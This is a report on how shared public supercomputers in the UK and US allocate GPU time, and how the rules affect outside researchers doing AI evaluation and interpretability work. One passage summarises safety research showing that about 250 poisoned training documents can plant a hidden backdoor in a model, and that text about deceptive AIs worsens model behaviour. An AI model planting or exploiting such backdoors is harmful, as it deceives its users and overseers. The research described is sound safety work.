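# Access rules for shared supercomputers and who can run AI research on them

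## Shared supercomputers, GPU hours, and what evaluation and interpretability work needs

A shared supercomputer is a large machine that a government or a group of universities pays for and that many research projects use at once. For decades, the typical users were physicists, chemists and climate scientists running simulations. AI researchers now use these machines too, because the newest ones contain thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train and run large AI models. Some of these researchers study existing models instead of building new ones. They work on evaluation, which means testing what a model can do or how it behaves, mainly by running it on many tasks, or on interpretability, which is research on how a model works inside. Few of them outside the AI companies own enough GPUs for the larger models, so the rules for sharing public machines largely determine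 which models they can study, and how thoroughly.

### From application to running job

A researcher who wants time on a shared machine applies to an allocation programme. If the application succeeds, the programme awards an allocation, which is a grant of computing time to a named project for a fixed period. Project members then submit jobs to a queue managed by software called a batch scheduler, which starts each job when enough processors are free.

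The organisation that runs a shared supercomputer often doesn't decide who gets time on it. Isambard-AI, a UK supercomputer with more than 5,000 GPUs, belongs to the University of Bristol's supercomputing centre, BriCS. But according to BriCS's *Applying for Access*, outside bodies award the time, and BriCS may not grant or extend an allocation itself. A project that runs short has to ask the body that made the award for more time.

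Programmes count time in GPU hours or node hours. A GPU hour is one graphics processor reserved for one hour. A node is one server, and a node hour covers all the processors in it. BriCS's *Accounting* says each Isambard-AI node has four GPUs, so an award of 10,000 GPU hours appears in a project's account as 2,500 node hours. Anyone comparing two programmes has to check the unit, because confusing the two would misstate an Isambard-AI award by a factor of four.

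Shared supercomputers charge for what a job reserves, whether or not the job uses it. Isambard-AI charges a job that reserves two GPUs and all 288 of a node's ordinary processor cores for the whole node, because nobody else can use the two remaining GPUs. Discoverer's *SLURM GPU billing*, the guide for a supercomputer in Bulgaria, describes two separate counters, one for GPU time and one for a weighted sum of everything else on the server. Isambard-AI starts a new job only if the remaining balance covers the time it requests. Saving hours for later is risky because BriCS cancels any unused balance when the project ends, and some allocations require a minimum rate of use per month or quarter.

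The call for applications sets the other terms. Eligibility rules determine who may apply, usually by type of employer. A maximum request stops one project from taking too much time. A minimum request, the smallest amount of time a project may apply for, spares reviewers from assessing many small applications and keeps an expensive machine for work that cheaper ones cannot do. It also excludes small projects, however good the idea. Not every call sets a minimum. UKRI (2025), the UK's main public research funder, set no formal minimum or maximum for Isambard 3, a Bristol machine whose main nodes have no GPUs, but limited projects to three months.

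### Evaluation is mostly inference

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, by passing very large amounts of data through it. The GPUs in a big training run work in sync for weeks and constantly exchange results. Inference means running the finished model to get outputs or internal states. Most evaluations involve little more than inference. The researcher loads the model, gives it questions and scores the answers. The questions don't depend on one another, so the work needs only enough GPUs to hold one copy of the model, and a researcher can run more copies in parallel to finish sooner.

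Evaluation can still take many GPU hours, because evaluators deliberately run each question many times. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports testing 20 models on four mathematics benchmarks of 30 questions each, with 80 attempts at every question. The 192,000 runs took 7,445 GPU hours. Individual models took between 48 and 894 GPU hours on the same questions, depending mostly on how efficiently each one generated its answers.

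Evaluations also need repeating because results depend on how the tester asks the questions. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compared evaluation set-ups on 26 small models with 2 billion parameters each, at 11 points in each model's training. Two reasonable set-ups ranked six Norwegian models in largely opposite orders. The team repeated the comparison on three larger models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, at between 10 and 45 points in their training. Norway's computing agency, Sigma2, gave the project access to LUMI, a shared European supercomputer in Finland.

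Evaluators can often test less when the question set is fixed. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports that HELM, a broad benchmark from 2022, needed 540 to 4,200 GPU hours for each open model, and that later work cut the computation by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking. For agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with tools, the reduction is only a factor of 2 to 3.5. Measuring reliability takes more computation because it requires repeated runs. On one agent benchmark, a success rate of 60% on a single run fell to 25% when the agent had to succeed eight times in a row.

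Some evaluations include training. MLE-Bench, for example, has an agent train models for 75 machine-learning competitions, which takes 1,800 GPU hours per pass. Such evaluations are the exception, but a rule that admits only training or only inference would allow only part of each one.

An evaluator can also avoid supercomputers by paying a company to run the model and using it through an API, an interface that takes in text and sends back text. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that its main benchmark runs cost several hundred dollars in API fees. Few options are better for a short test of a popular model. An API works less well when the tester must know exactly what ran, or when the model is unusual, since most companies don't offer, for example, a half-trained checkpoint of a Norwegian model. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), one obstacle for outside assessors is that it is difficult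 to verify when a model has changed, for example through quantisation, which stores the parameters at lower precision to save memory.

### Interpretability needs the inside of the model

An ordinary API is of little use for interpretability. Researchers want activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes on the way to an answer, or gradients, which measure how a small change in one of those numbers would alter the result. Often they also want to change the numbers. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a model of 8 billion parameters. The researchers feed it the opening words "The truth is the", set three chosen values in one layer to 10, and let the computation continue. The model then produces "lie" instead of "truth". Commercial APIs do not expose the layer, so nobody can run this experiment through one.

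Developers could give outsiders access to their models, and a few arrangements partly do this. Access is usually described as ranging from black-box (outputs only) to white-box (activations, parameters and architecture). *Frontier AI Auditing* describes third-party access as often black-box and at the developer's discretion. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) places full activations and gradients at its highest access level, beyond the state of the art under the EU's code of practice for AI developers.

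That leaves open-weight models, which anyone can download but which are harder to run. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that on a conventional supercomputer, each researcher has to load and manage a separate copy of the model on reserved processors, even if another team is studying the same model. *Reasoning Shift* ran its benchmarks through an API, but ran its analysis experiments and the tests of one open model on local hardware, which took up to 1,000 GPU hours.

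### What the machines were set up for

The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) in Tennessee operates the supercomputer Frontier under a US Department of Energy mandate to devote much of the machine to very large jobs. Under the queue rules in OLCF's *Frontier User Guide*, a job that requests 5,645 nodes or more enters the queue as if it had already waited eight days, and it may run for 12 hours. A job on 91 nodes or fewer gets no head start and must finish within two hours. A separate queue takes small jobs for up to 24 hours, but each user can run only one at a time. These rules are sensible for a climate simulation that uses half the machine but poorly suited to an evaluation that needs one node for five days.

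*AI Factories* (Garcia Lopez, Barcelona Pons and colleagues, 2025) compares supercomputers with commercial clouds and describes a deeper mismatch between supercomputers and inference. In their account, training suits a supercomputer because each job receives a fixed set of processors and keeps it for hours or days. Demand for inference rises and falls, and users expect an answer at once, but a supercomputer's queue can take minutes or days to provide processors.

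This is true of a public chatbot but only partly true of research. An evaluator with 192,000 questions does not need immediate answers, so the questions can wait in a queue overnight. They also split into small pieces, which makes them suitable for backfilling, where the scheduler runs short jobs in gaps while a large job waits for its processors. For this kind of work, the rules on minimum request size and eligible uses are more of an obstacle than the hardware.

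Interpretability work is harder to fit in because much of it involves trying something, looking at the result and trying something else, while a model that takes up several servers stays loaded. BriCS's *Job scheduling* lists a 24-hour limit for standard jobs on Isambard-AI, which leaves room for maintenance and stops anyone from holding nodes for days. Longer jobs have to save their state and queue again. A small pool of nodes is available for interactive sessions of up to 16 GPUs and eight hours, at a 50% surcharge. A full session is charged as 48 node hours, or 192 GPU hours, including the time the researcher spends thinking between runs.

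### Three example projects

How much an access rule matters depends on the size of the project. The three projects below are hypothetical and use round numbers. Each assumes nodes with four 96 GB GPUs, as BriCS's *System Specifications* lists for Isambard-AI. Memory requirements determine how many GPUs each project needs. A parameter is usually stored in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model's weights take 2 GB per billion parameters.

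The small evaluation tests four models, each with 70 billion parameters and 140 GB of weights. Two GPUs could just about hold the weights, but a full node of four GPUs has 384 GB, which leaves room for the working memory a model needs to process many questions at once. Each model runs for five days.

The mid-size interpretability study uses one model of 400 billion parameters, with 800 GB of weights. Nine GPUs would hold the weights with little room for anything else. Allocating whole nodes raises the number to 12, and since engineers usually split a model across a power of two, the study uses 16 GPUs with 1,536 GB of memory in total. This leaves about half the memory for stored activations and gradients. The model stays loaded for 60 days.

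The large evaluation campaign uses 64 GPUs continuously for 65 days. Those GPUs can hold 16 copies of a 70-billion-parameter model at once, or four copies of the 400-billion-parameter model.

| Project | Working | GPU hours | Node hours | Cost at $2.50 per GPU hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small evaluation | 4 models × 4 GPUs × 5 days × 24 hours | 1,920 | 480 | $4,800 |
| Mid-size interpretability study | 16 GPUs × 60 days × 24 hours | 23,040 | 5,760 | $57,600 |
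| Large evaluation campaign | 64 GPUs × 65 days × 24 hours | 99,840 | 24,960 | $249,600 |

The price in the last column is the hourly rate that *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* uses for an H100, a common data-centre GPU. At that rate, a modest research grant could cover the small evaluation without a supercomputer. Most people paying personally could not afford the other two.

The projects need roughly 2,000, 23,000 and 100,000 GPU hours. The small evaluation is in the normal range for published work. The mathematics test of 20 models averaged about 370 GPU hours per model, so four models at that rate would take roughly 1,500. The large campaign needs more than 13 times the GPU hours of that entire study, so it represents an ambitious programme of repeated agent tests, not a typical paper. The number of GPUs alone is a poor guide to the size of a project. *GISTBench* (2026),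 a test of how well models infer people's interests, also used 64 GPUs for its scoring, but the scoring took about 760 GPU hours, or half a day on all of them.

The mid-size figure is the most sensitive to its assumptions. With 12 GPUs, it falls to 17,280 GPU hours. Quantising the weights to 4 bits shrinks the model to 200 GB, which fits on a single node, and cuts the total to 5,760 GPU hours. But quantisation alters the activations the study is meant to measure, so a researcher may have good reason to avoid it. A team could also use fewer GPU hours by releasing its GPUs every night, but it would have to queue again and reload 800 GB each morning.

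A model with 400 billion parameters is not especially large by the standards of late 2026. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists models with 428 billion parameters from MiniMax, 816 billion from Meta, a trillion from Mistral and 2.8 trillion from Moonshot AI (Kimi K3.1 Pro). Most of these use only a small share of their parameters for any one word (104 billion in Kimi's case), which saves computation but little memory, since the rest must still be kept in memory. At 16 bits per parameter, the Meta model would already be too large for the 16 GPUs used in the mid-size study.

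Kimi K3, the base for K3.1 Pro, comes with most of its weights in 4-bit form, but NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* deployment guide still uses 32 H200 GPUs or 16 newer GB200 GPUs for one copy. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of the widely used inference program vLLM, describes 8 GPUs of the most recent generation as the easiest way to run it. A public machine bought two or three years ago does not have those GPUs. Running the model on 32 GPUs for 60 days would take 46,080 GPU hours, twice the mid-size example.

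### Who counts as independent

People who call for independent research on AI can mean research by external researchers or by unaffiliated ones. An external researcher studies a model without working for its developer. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which is about assessment by third parties, uses this sense, and a professor with a large laboratory easily qualifies. An unaffiliated researcher is an external researcher who also has no university, charity or company to apply through.

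The difference matters because the case for outside scrutiny depends on researchers being independent of the developer, while access to shared machines usually depends on who employs the applicant. Among the routes that BriCS lists, the University of Bristol's own share of Isambard-AI is for its permanent academic staff, another route is for UK startups, and the periodic calls for Isambard 3 are for research organisations that can receive UKRI funding. A funder can truthfully say that it supports independent researchers even if it has no application route for unaffiliated ones.

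Three example applicants illustrate the difference. They are equally skilled, live where the relevant programme operates, and might each propose any of the three projects.

- The university lecturer has a permanent academic post and can lead a project in the university's name. The university signs the terms of use and answers for the lecturer's conduct on the machine.
- The nonprofit researcher works for a registered charity with a handful of staff. The charity can sign a contract, but it awards no degrees and no public funder has recognised it as a research organisation.
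- The unaffiliated researcher lives on savings or a personal grant and has published good work under their own name. No organisation employs them, and none can sign for them.

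## United Kingdom: the AI Research Resource

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is the UK government's programme of free computing time on AI supercomputers. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that its first stage had £250 million in funding and centred on Isambard-AI in Bristol and a smaller Cambridge machine called Dawn. The government has since pledged more than £1 billion to make AIRR twenty times larger by 2030. Zenith, a newer Cambridge machine, replaced Dawn in the open calls in October 2026.

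UKRI runs most of the calls jointly with the government department for science, which was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until the summer of 2026 and is now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). Successful applicants get computing time but no money. Under the general conditions in *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, every project must take place in the UK and aim to deliver benefits there.

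### Routes and sizes

AIRR awards time through several routes, each with its own size, duration and eligible applicants.

| Route | GPU hours per project | Duration | Eligible applicants | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 10,000, plus one possible top-up of 5,000 | 3 months | Businesses, charities, other nonprofits, research organisations | Open |
| Rapid Access | 20,000, plus one possible top-up of 10,000 | 3 months | Micro, small and medium businesses | Open |
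| Innovator | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months | As for Gateway | Closed in January 2026 |
| AI for Science | 200,000 to 1 million | 6 months | Universities, other research bodies, charities, businesses | Closed in December 2025 |
| AI open access | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | Academia, industry, public sector, other organisations | Closed in July 2026 |

Gateway is the usual access route. UKRI's Gateway call, *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, lists intended uses that include first-time access, testing new code and benchmarking before a larger application. A project that has used more than 90% of its hours, and still has time to use more, can ask once for an extra 50%. Rapid Access works the same way but is for companies developing AI products before launch. The Rapid Access version of UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* gives a target of access within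 two weeks. Gateway applicants can expect to wait about a month.

The three larger routes each had a fixed deadline. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers* lists a budget of 2 million GPU hours for the Innovator route, enough for 40 projects of the smallest size or 13 of the largest. Applicants for AI for Science had to request at least 200,000 GPU hours, according to *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025), and had six months to use them, according to UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*. The government's *AI open access call* (2026) then covered almost the full range of project sizes allowed under those two routes. Its budget was up to 8 million GPU hours, enough for 160 projects of the minimum size or five of the maximum.

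Only the Gateway and Rapid Access routes are open now. The programme's home page, *AI Research Resource*, links to guidance for only those two. A researcher who needs more than 15,000 GPU hours and does not work for a small company therefore has to wait for a new call.

Some computing time is allocated outside the general calls. The Sovereign AI Fund, a government fund for AI startups, offers up to 1 million GPU hours per company. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* lists "trust & assurance" among the focus areas, so a startup that tests AI models could qualify, but it would also have to show strategic relevance to the UK and a plan for growth. That round has also closed. UKRI has set aside another 6 million GPU hours over three years for holders of one fellowship, according to its *Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships EOI for AI Research Resource*.

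### The gap between 15,000 and 50,000 GPU hours

For anyone outside a small business, the largest Gateway award is 15,000 GPU hours, and the smallest open access award was 50,000. The mid-size interpretability study needs 23,040 GPU hours, which falls between the two.

A basic Gateway award would run the study's 16 GPUs for 26 days, and the top-up would extend this to 39, but the model has to stay loaded for 60 days. An award of 50,000 GPU hours would last 130 days, more than twice as long as needed. Studying two such models would take 46,080 GPU hours, which is below the 50,000-hour minimum.

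A researcher could try to work around the gap, but each option has a drawback. UKRI lets one person submit any number of Gateway applications, but each project must stand alone, so a researcher cannot simply split one study in two. A second application also loses the priority that UKRI gives to first-time users. Running the model on 12 GPUs would still take more than 15,000 GPU hours. Storing the weights at 4 bits would bring the study well within a basic Gateway award, provided the researcher can accept the changes in the activations. Asking for 50,000 GPU hours and using half would mean overstating the project's needs.

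Rapid Access would cover the study, since 20,000 GPU hours plus the top-up comes to 30,000. A startup, unlike a university laboratory, can therefore get an award of the right size, but it would have to present the work as early product development.

Permanent academic staff at the University of Bristol can also use the university's 5% share of Isambard-AI (Williams, 2025, *The Isambard supercomputers*). Under the university's published rules for staff, a project starts with 1,000 node hours and can add five top-ups of 500 in a year, for a total of 3,500 node hours, or 14,000 GPU hours. Staff can also request one-off awards of up to 1,000 node hours, each valid for 31 days, when the machine has spare time. Three of these awards would bring the total to 26,000 GPU hours, enough for the mid-size study. The university usually decides within a week. However, the one-off awards depend on spare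 time, which is scarce on a busy machine.

The Gateway time limit can also be more restrictive than the limit on GPU hours. A project that suits a single four-GPU node, such as the small evaluation, would need 104 days to use 10,000 GPU hours, but it has only three months. It would therefore also miss the 90% threshold for a top-up.

### Who may lead a project

A Gateway project lead must have a contract with an organisation, and the contract must outlast the project. This is a light requirement for a three-month project, and a postdoctoral researcher can meet it. The open access call was stricter, and leads of academic projects had to be employees at lecturer level or equivalent. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, its version of the open access call, made an exception for research software engineers and other technical staff, who counted as academic employees and could lead projects on the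 same terms.

The lecturer rule applied only to academic projects, so it did not affect charities. A lead could qualify through "a substantial relationship" with an organisation instead of a contract. UKRI did not define the phrase, but it might cover the unpaid founder of a small charity. The contract rule is harder for charities to meet than for universities, because a charity funded by one-year grants may have nobody whose contract outlasts a 12-month project.

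For Gateway, UKRI accepts registered businesses of any size, charities, other nonprofits, and research organisations that can receive its funding, which include universities and NHS bodies. The applicant must be an organisation. UKRI describes Gateway as a route for "academia, commercial and individual research", but the eligibility rules on the same page have no category for individuals. The Innovator call had the same mismatch. "Individual research" may refer to a single researcher working alone inside an institution.

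The rules on email addresses have become stricter. DSIT and UKRI's *AIRR Portal* (2025) stated only a preference for organisational addresses over personal ones. The current Gateway call requires official organisational addresses for every team member and rules out Gmail by name. A small charity that uses free email accounts would have to set up its own domain before applying.

The contract for using Isambard-AI is another barrier for unaffiliated researchers, who have no institution to sign for. Under the University of Bristol's *Access Terms*, each user enters into the contract on behalf of an institution or other legal entity and guarantees that they have the authority to do so. The institution must cover the university's costs if a third party brings a claim over how the institution used the system, while the university caps most of its own liability at £1,000.

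An unaffiliated researcher can't easily get access by joining someone else's project, because a project may create further accounts only for employees of institutions that UKRI named on its award. The rules for Bristol's own share of the machine are looser and let visiting academics and holders of honorary titles use a project account, though not lead a project. An honorary post at Bristol is therefore probably the most realistic route for an unaffiliated researcher.

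The terms also require users to share useful findings with the public and prohibit commercial use. Most academic evaluators intend to publish anyway, but an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement with an AI company would have trouble meeting both obligations. The terms also prohibit use for fraud, terrorism or abusive purposes. Testing whether a model would help a fraudster has a different purpose from committing fraud, but the terms don't explicitly exempt such tests, so a careful evaluator would ask first.

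### Which subjects qualify

Gateway has a broad scope. UKRI's examples of suitable research include algorithms that resist adversarial attacks, algorithms that can explain their decisions, and methods for detecting bias. Interpretability fits this list fairly well. Evaluation fits less neatly because most of the examples involve developing something rather than testing what someone else has developed. UKRI also scores the "novelty or innovation" in how a project uses AI, and how well the project supports the government's industrial strategy, missions or other policy priorities. A plan to run standard tests on four existing models could score poorly on novelty even if the results would be useful. A plan to develop a new way of testing models would have a better chance.

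The open access call was narrower, giving priority to engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research, quantum technology and "AI for scientific discovery". A team checking whether a medical model gives safe advice could apply under medical research, but a team studying deception in a general chatbot had no obvious category. Its best option was AI for scientific discovery, which had taken over the subjects of the Innovator route, including "novel algorithms and software tools". New interpretability methods could reasonably count as software tools, though the team would still have needed to persuade reviewers that its work served scientific discovery.

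In June 2025, the *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) offered large awards and named fundamental AI research as a priority, alongside bioscience, materials and defence. It accepted only research groups in universities and public sector research organisations, and it closed after a week. Later calls admitted more kinds of organisation, but their largest awards focused more on applying AI to other sciences.

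In *Node to Node*, a mid-2026 BriCS interview, Emma Hindley, the DSIT official in charge of the programme, said that some users study AI itself and that the programme is about advancing science in general, not particular areas. This describes Gateway fairly, but under the open access call, applicants for 100,000 GPU hours had to meet criteria that put alignment with the priority areas first.

### Proof of need and co-funding

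Open access applicants also had to show that they had used GPUs before and that their progress depended on getting more. This is a sensible safeguard, since a team that has never run a large job can waste a lot of expensive computing time. But it is awkward for evaluators who have always worked through APIs, because they may have years of experience and no record of GPU use. A Gateway project can provide that record. For the Innovator route, UKRI expected applicants to have already used Gateway or Rapid Access. If they hadn't, it held back the full award until a trial month had shown that the project worked.

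Evaluators can make a good case for more computing time when their results are unstable. If a model's ranking changes with the number of attempts or the wording of the questions, a pilot study can show this, and the team can calculate how many more runs it needs. Interpretability researchers have to argue from the size of the model. They can say that a finding from a model with 8 billion parameters may not hold for one with 400 billion, but they cannot show this until they have access to the larger machine.

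Free computing time from the government counts as a subsidy, so in most projects run by non-academic organisations it may make up only part of the total cost. Universities are exempt from this rule. For small organisations, the limit is 70% of eligible costs in feasibility studies and industrial research, and 45% in experimental development, which is closer to a finished product. For medium-sized organisations, the limits are 60% and 35%.

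The computing time for the large evaluation campaign would cost $249,600 at the commercial rate of $2.50 per GPU hour. If BIST valued the time at that rate, a small charity doing industrial research would need a project with total eligible costs of about $357,000, of which it would have to fund $107,000 itself. For experimental development, the charity's share would be $305,000. A full Gateway award, worth $25,000, would require about $10,700 at the lower level of co-funding. UKRI lists software development and staff training among the costs it welcomes, so part of a researcher's salary may well count towards the total.

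In the open access call, only research organisations could submit projects as fundamental research. The nonprofit researcher's charity does not have that status, so it would have had to present an interpretability study as a feasibility study or industrial research, and co-fund it. A university could have submitted the same study as fundamental research without declaring its costs.

### How UKRI selects projects

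The open access call used distributed peer review, in which applicants review one another's applications. The selection had five steps:

1. UKRI checked that each application was eligible and within the scope of the call.
2. Each applicant received up to five other applications, with requests of varying size, and had three to four weeks to review them. *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance* (2026) told reviewers to give between one and five stars and to write at least 250 words of feedback.
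3. UKRI sorted the applications into three tiers.
4. Applications in the top tier had first claim on the available time. If there was not enough for all of them, UKRI could use partial randomisation, a lottery among applications that had already passed the quality threshold. The middle tier could receive whatever remained, again partly by lottery.
5. Staff from UKRI and BIST made the final decision.

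Anyone who missed the review deadline had their own application rejected automatically. Repeatedly giving low scores without good reason led to the same result.

To discourage reviewers from marking down their rivals, UKRI divided applicants into pools and had each person review applications from a different pool. This removed the direct reward for dishonest scores, because each pool had its own share of the budget and a low score in another pool did not free any time for the reviewer's own project. *AIRR access* (2025), UKRI's rules for the earlier Innovator trial, describes the process as extremely difficult to game.

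It doesn't ensure that reviewers know the subject. According to the guidance, they might receive applications from other disciplines. In a call aimed at fusion, medicine and materials, many applicants would presumably have come from those fields. An interpretability proposal could therefore have gone to five people who had never worked on the subject. They would have had to judge, among other things, how well it matched a list of scientific priorities. An expert panel can include one or two specialists for such cases. AI for Science used an independent panel of AI researchers, other scientists and computing experts, but its minimum request of 200,000 GPU hours was too high for all three example projects.

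UKRI was still changing its review method during the Innovator call. In November 2025, it planned to send each application to two expert reviewers (UKRI, 2025). By 8 December, less than six weeks before the deadline, it had switched to distributed peer review and told anyone who objected not to apply.

Gateway selection is quicker. One member of the UKRI and BIST team reads each application and places it in one of three tiers. Every two weeks, the team works out how much time it can award, given the projects already running and how busy the machines are. It awards time to the top tier first, giving priority to people new to AIRR and drawing lots if necessary. Applications in the middle tier may then enter a lottery for any remaining time. Unsuccessful applications do not carry over to the next round, so the researcher has to apply again.

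This system works fairly well for a newcomer with a small evaluation, because the form is short, the wait is about a month, and newcomers get priority. It works less well for an established evaluator who wants to test each new model as it appears. That person would apply several times a year, lose the newcomer's priority after the first application, and wait about a month each time while the models got older.

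A large award does not guarantee steady use of the machine. UKRI sets usage quotas for open access projects to keep demand predictable. If a quota spread the large campaign's 99,840 GPU hours evenly over six months, the team could run only about 23 GPUs at a time instead of the planned 64. UKRI and BIST may also pause a project to make room for high-priority work or urgent national needs. They promise as much notice as possible and help with rescheduling. An evaluation can usually stop and restart without much harm, but a pause is more disruptive for an interpretability team partway through a series of experiments, and worse still for anyone trying to publish results before a model goes out of date.

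### Demand, and the safety projects that got time

The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* reports that Isambard-AI had around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year, and that every call was oversubscribed. In the mid-2026 interview, BriCS director Simon McIntosh-Smith said the machine was always full.

Startups alone have requested more computing time than Isambard-AI could supply in a year. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports more than 200 applications in three months, requesting over 67 million GPU hours in total. Isambard-AI's 5,448 GPUs would provide about 48 million GPU hours if they all ran without interruption for a year. The fund responded by doubling the time available to the startups it supports. Until new capacity arrives, giving startups more time on a full machine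 leaves less for other users.

These figures show demand for the machine, but neither the university's account nor the fund's announcement gives success rates, so applicants can't tell from them whether a charity or an evaluation project has a realistic chance. In November 2026, BIST published a baseline evaluation by the consultancy London Economics, covering AIRR's set-up and first phase of operation.

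Acknowledgements in research papers give some evidence of the kinds of research AIRR supports. *MoRFI* (2026), an interpretability paper, acknowledges AIRR for time on Isambard-AI. It examines three existing models using sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's activations down into parts that people may be able to understand. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025), a paper on models that answer questions about video, has the same acknowledgement. Research on existing models can therefore get time on Isambard-AI, although the acknowledgements do not show which access route the projects used.

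The ten projects that the University of Bristol chose to mark the machine's first anniversary also include two on AI safety. Geodesic Research, a small nonprofit, ran one with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that studies risks from advanced AI. They trained language models from scratch on data that included invented news, articles and fiction about AI. Models trained on text about deceptive or power-seeking AIs behaved worse, and those trained on text about helpful AIs behaved better. Positive stories had a strong effect even when they made up only 0.1% of the training data. The other project, by AISI with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that about 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a hidden vulnerability in a model, almost regardless of the model's size.

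Both of these safety projects trained new models, the kind of work Isambard-AI was designed for, and both had AISI as a partner. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a later paper from Geodesic, states in its acknowledgements that AISI granted the access to Isambard-AI and that the work would have been impossible without it. Geodesic resembles the nonprofit researcher's charity in that it depends on philanthropic funding and has another organisation as its fiscal sponsor. Its work is good evidence that such a group can use the machine productively, but weaker evidence that such groups can get access through the public calls, since at least this paper relied on a government institute's support.

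### How the example projects and applicants fare

The table combines the rules on size and people. It applies to applicants whose work is in scope and leaves out the special arrangements for Bristol staff and startups.

| Applicant | Small evaluation (1,920 GPU hours) | Mid-size interpretability study (23,040) | Large evaluation campaign (99,840) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University lecturer | Gateway, open now | No route of the right size | AI open access, now closed |
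| Nonprofit researcher | Gateway, open now, probably with co-funding | No route of the right size | AI open access with co-funding, now closed |
| Unaffiliated researcher | Not eligible | Not eligible | Not eligible |

The small evaluation needs less than a fifth of a Gateway award, so the lecturer could test many more models or repeat every run several times. The nonprofit researcher can do the same if the charity has a long enough contract, proper email addresses and some money for its share of the costs. The commercial price is only $4,800, so a charity in a hurry might sensibly pay it and skip the application.

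The large campaign had its best chance during the winter of 2025–26, because its size was in the middle of the Innovator range and that route was open to AI research in general. It was still the right size for the open access call, but the lecturer would have had to connect it to one of the scientific priorities. A campaign testing whether AI agents can carry out laboratory research reliably would have qualified more easily than one testing whether they deceive their users.

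The size of the project makes no difference for the unaffiliated researcher. Forming a company would formally satisfy some of the rules, because neither Gateway nor Rapid Access sets a minimum company size or age. The researcher would then need a contract with the company, an official email address and money for co-funding, and would be running the business that had to cover any third-party claims. This is a lot of work for an evaluation that needs one server for 20 days.

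### Cloud credits and a machine for inference

In July 2026 the government offered credits to spend with commercial cloud providers instead of time on its own machines. The *Cloud access call* (2026) gave small and medium businesses one week to apply for up to £400,000 each, and the government planned to support about 20 projects. If too many businesses applied, officials would filter the applications by national benefit and deliverability, then hold a ballot.

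Each award was large for evaluation work. Even at one dollar to the pound, £400,000 would buy 160,000 GPU hours at $2.50 each, more than the large campaign needs. Cloud servers also suit interpretability, because a researcher can keep a model loaded without returning to a queue every 24 hours. But universities and charities could not apply. The call was a pilot, and BIST has said further rounds may follow.

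The largest planned addition is a £750 million supercomputer. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice to institutions that might host it, describes a core of established hardware combined with newer chips that specialise in inference. The machine's intended uses include large-scale inference and AI agents. The budget includes £150 million for novel inference hardware, £250 million for further specialised equipment, and £350 million for the established hardware and the data centre. DSIT expects the first phase to start operating in early 2028 and the full service to start in the 2029/30 financial year.

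This should suit evaluation much better than a machine built mainly for training. It may be less useful for interpretability, since researchers in that field can use chips designed to produce answers quickly only if the software also lets them read and change a model's activations. Outside researchers will depend on DSIT for access, whichever institution hosts the machine. The department's notice reserves the access policy for DSIT, which will allocate time under the AIRR programme's own policy.

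## United States: NAIRR, ACCESS and the Department of Energy machines

Two US agencies run the main federal programmes that give outside researchers computing time. The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for supercomputers at universities and allocates time on them through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) and an older, general programme called ACCESS. The Department of Energy (DOE) separately allocates time on the larger machines at its national laboratories. The two NSF programmes overlap. According to NCSA's *DeltaAI Allocations*, ACCESS allocates most of the computing time on DeltaAI, a University of Illinois supercomputer, and NAIRR allocates a smaller portion.

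### NAIRR after the pilot

NSF launched NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024. The pilot combines time on existing government-funded machines with contributions from companies and nonprofits, such as cloud credits, software and access to hosted models. It has no supercomputer of its own. NSF counts more than 25 private-sector partners.

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026 (Government Executive, 2026) but continued, and in September NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a NAIRR Operations Center. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations* (Bruch, 2026) lists the centre's tasks, which include building a single national portal, supporting and training users, coordinating the organisations that supply computing time, and turning the pilot into a long-term service.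 The tasks do not include buying GPUs, so the award gives applicants a more dependable programme and better help, but no extra computing time.

The rules could still change. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) says the centre is still defining how the permanent resource will work. NAIRR also has no permanent status in law. A bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 that would give it that status, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*.

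NAIRR is small for a national programme. Bruch reports that it connected about 900 research teams and educators with resources in its first two and a half years. Isambard-AI alone had around 1,000 projects in its first year. In January 2026, *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) listed five government-funded machines with H100-generation GPUs. Together they have 1,360 of these GPUs, a quarter as many as Isambard-AI, and NAIRR gets only part of the time on at least some of the machines.

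### Four types of NAIRR application

| Type | Purpose and duration | Application | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research Resources | Most research, up to 12 months | Proposal of up to 3 pages | Within 3 months |
| Start-Up Projects | Testing on one machine or service, up to 3 months | Online form and optional 1-page document | Within 2 weeks |
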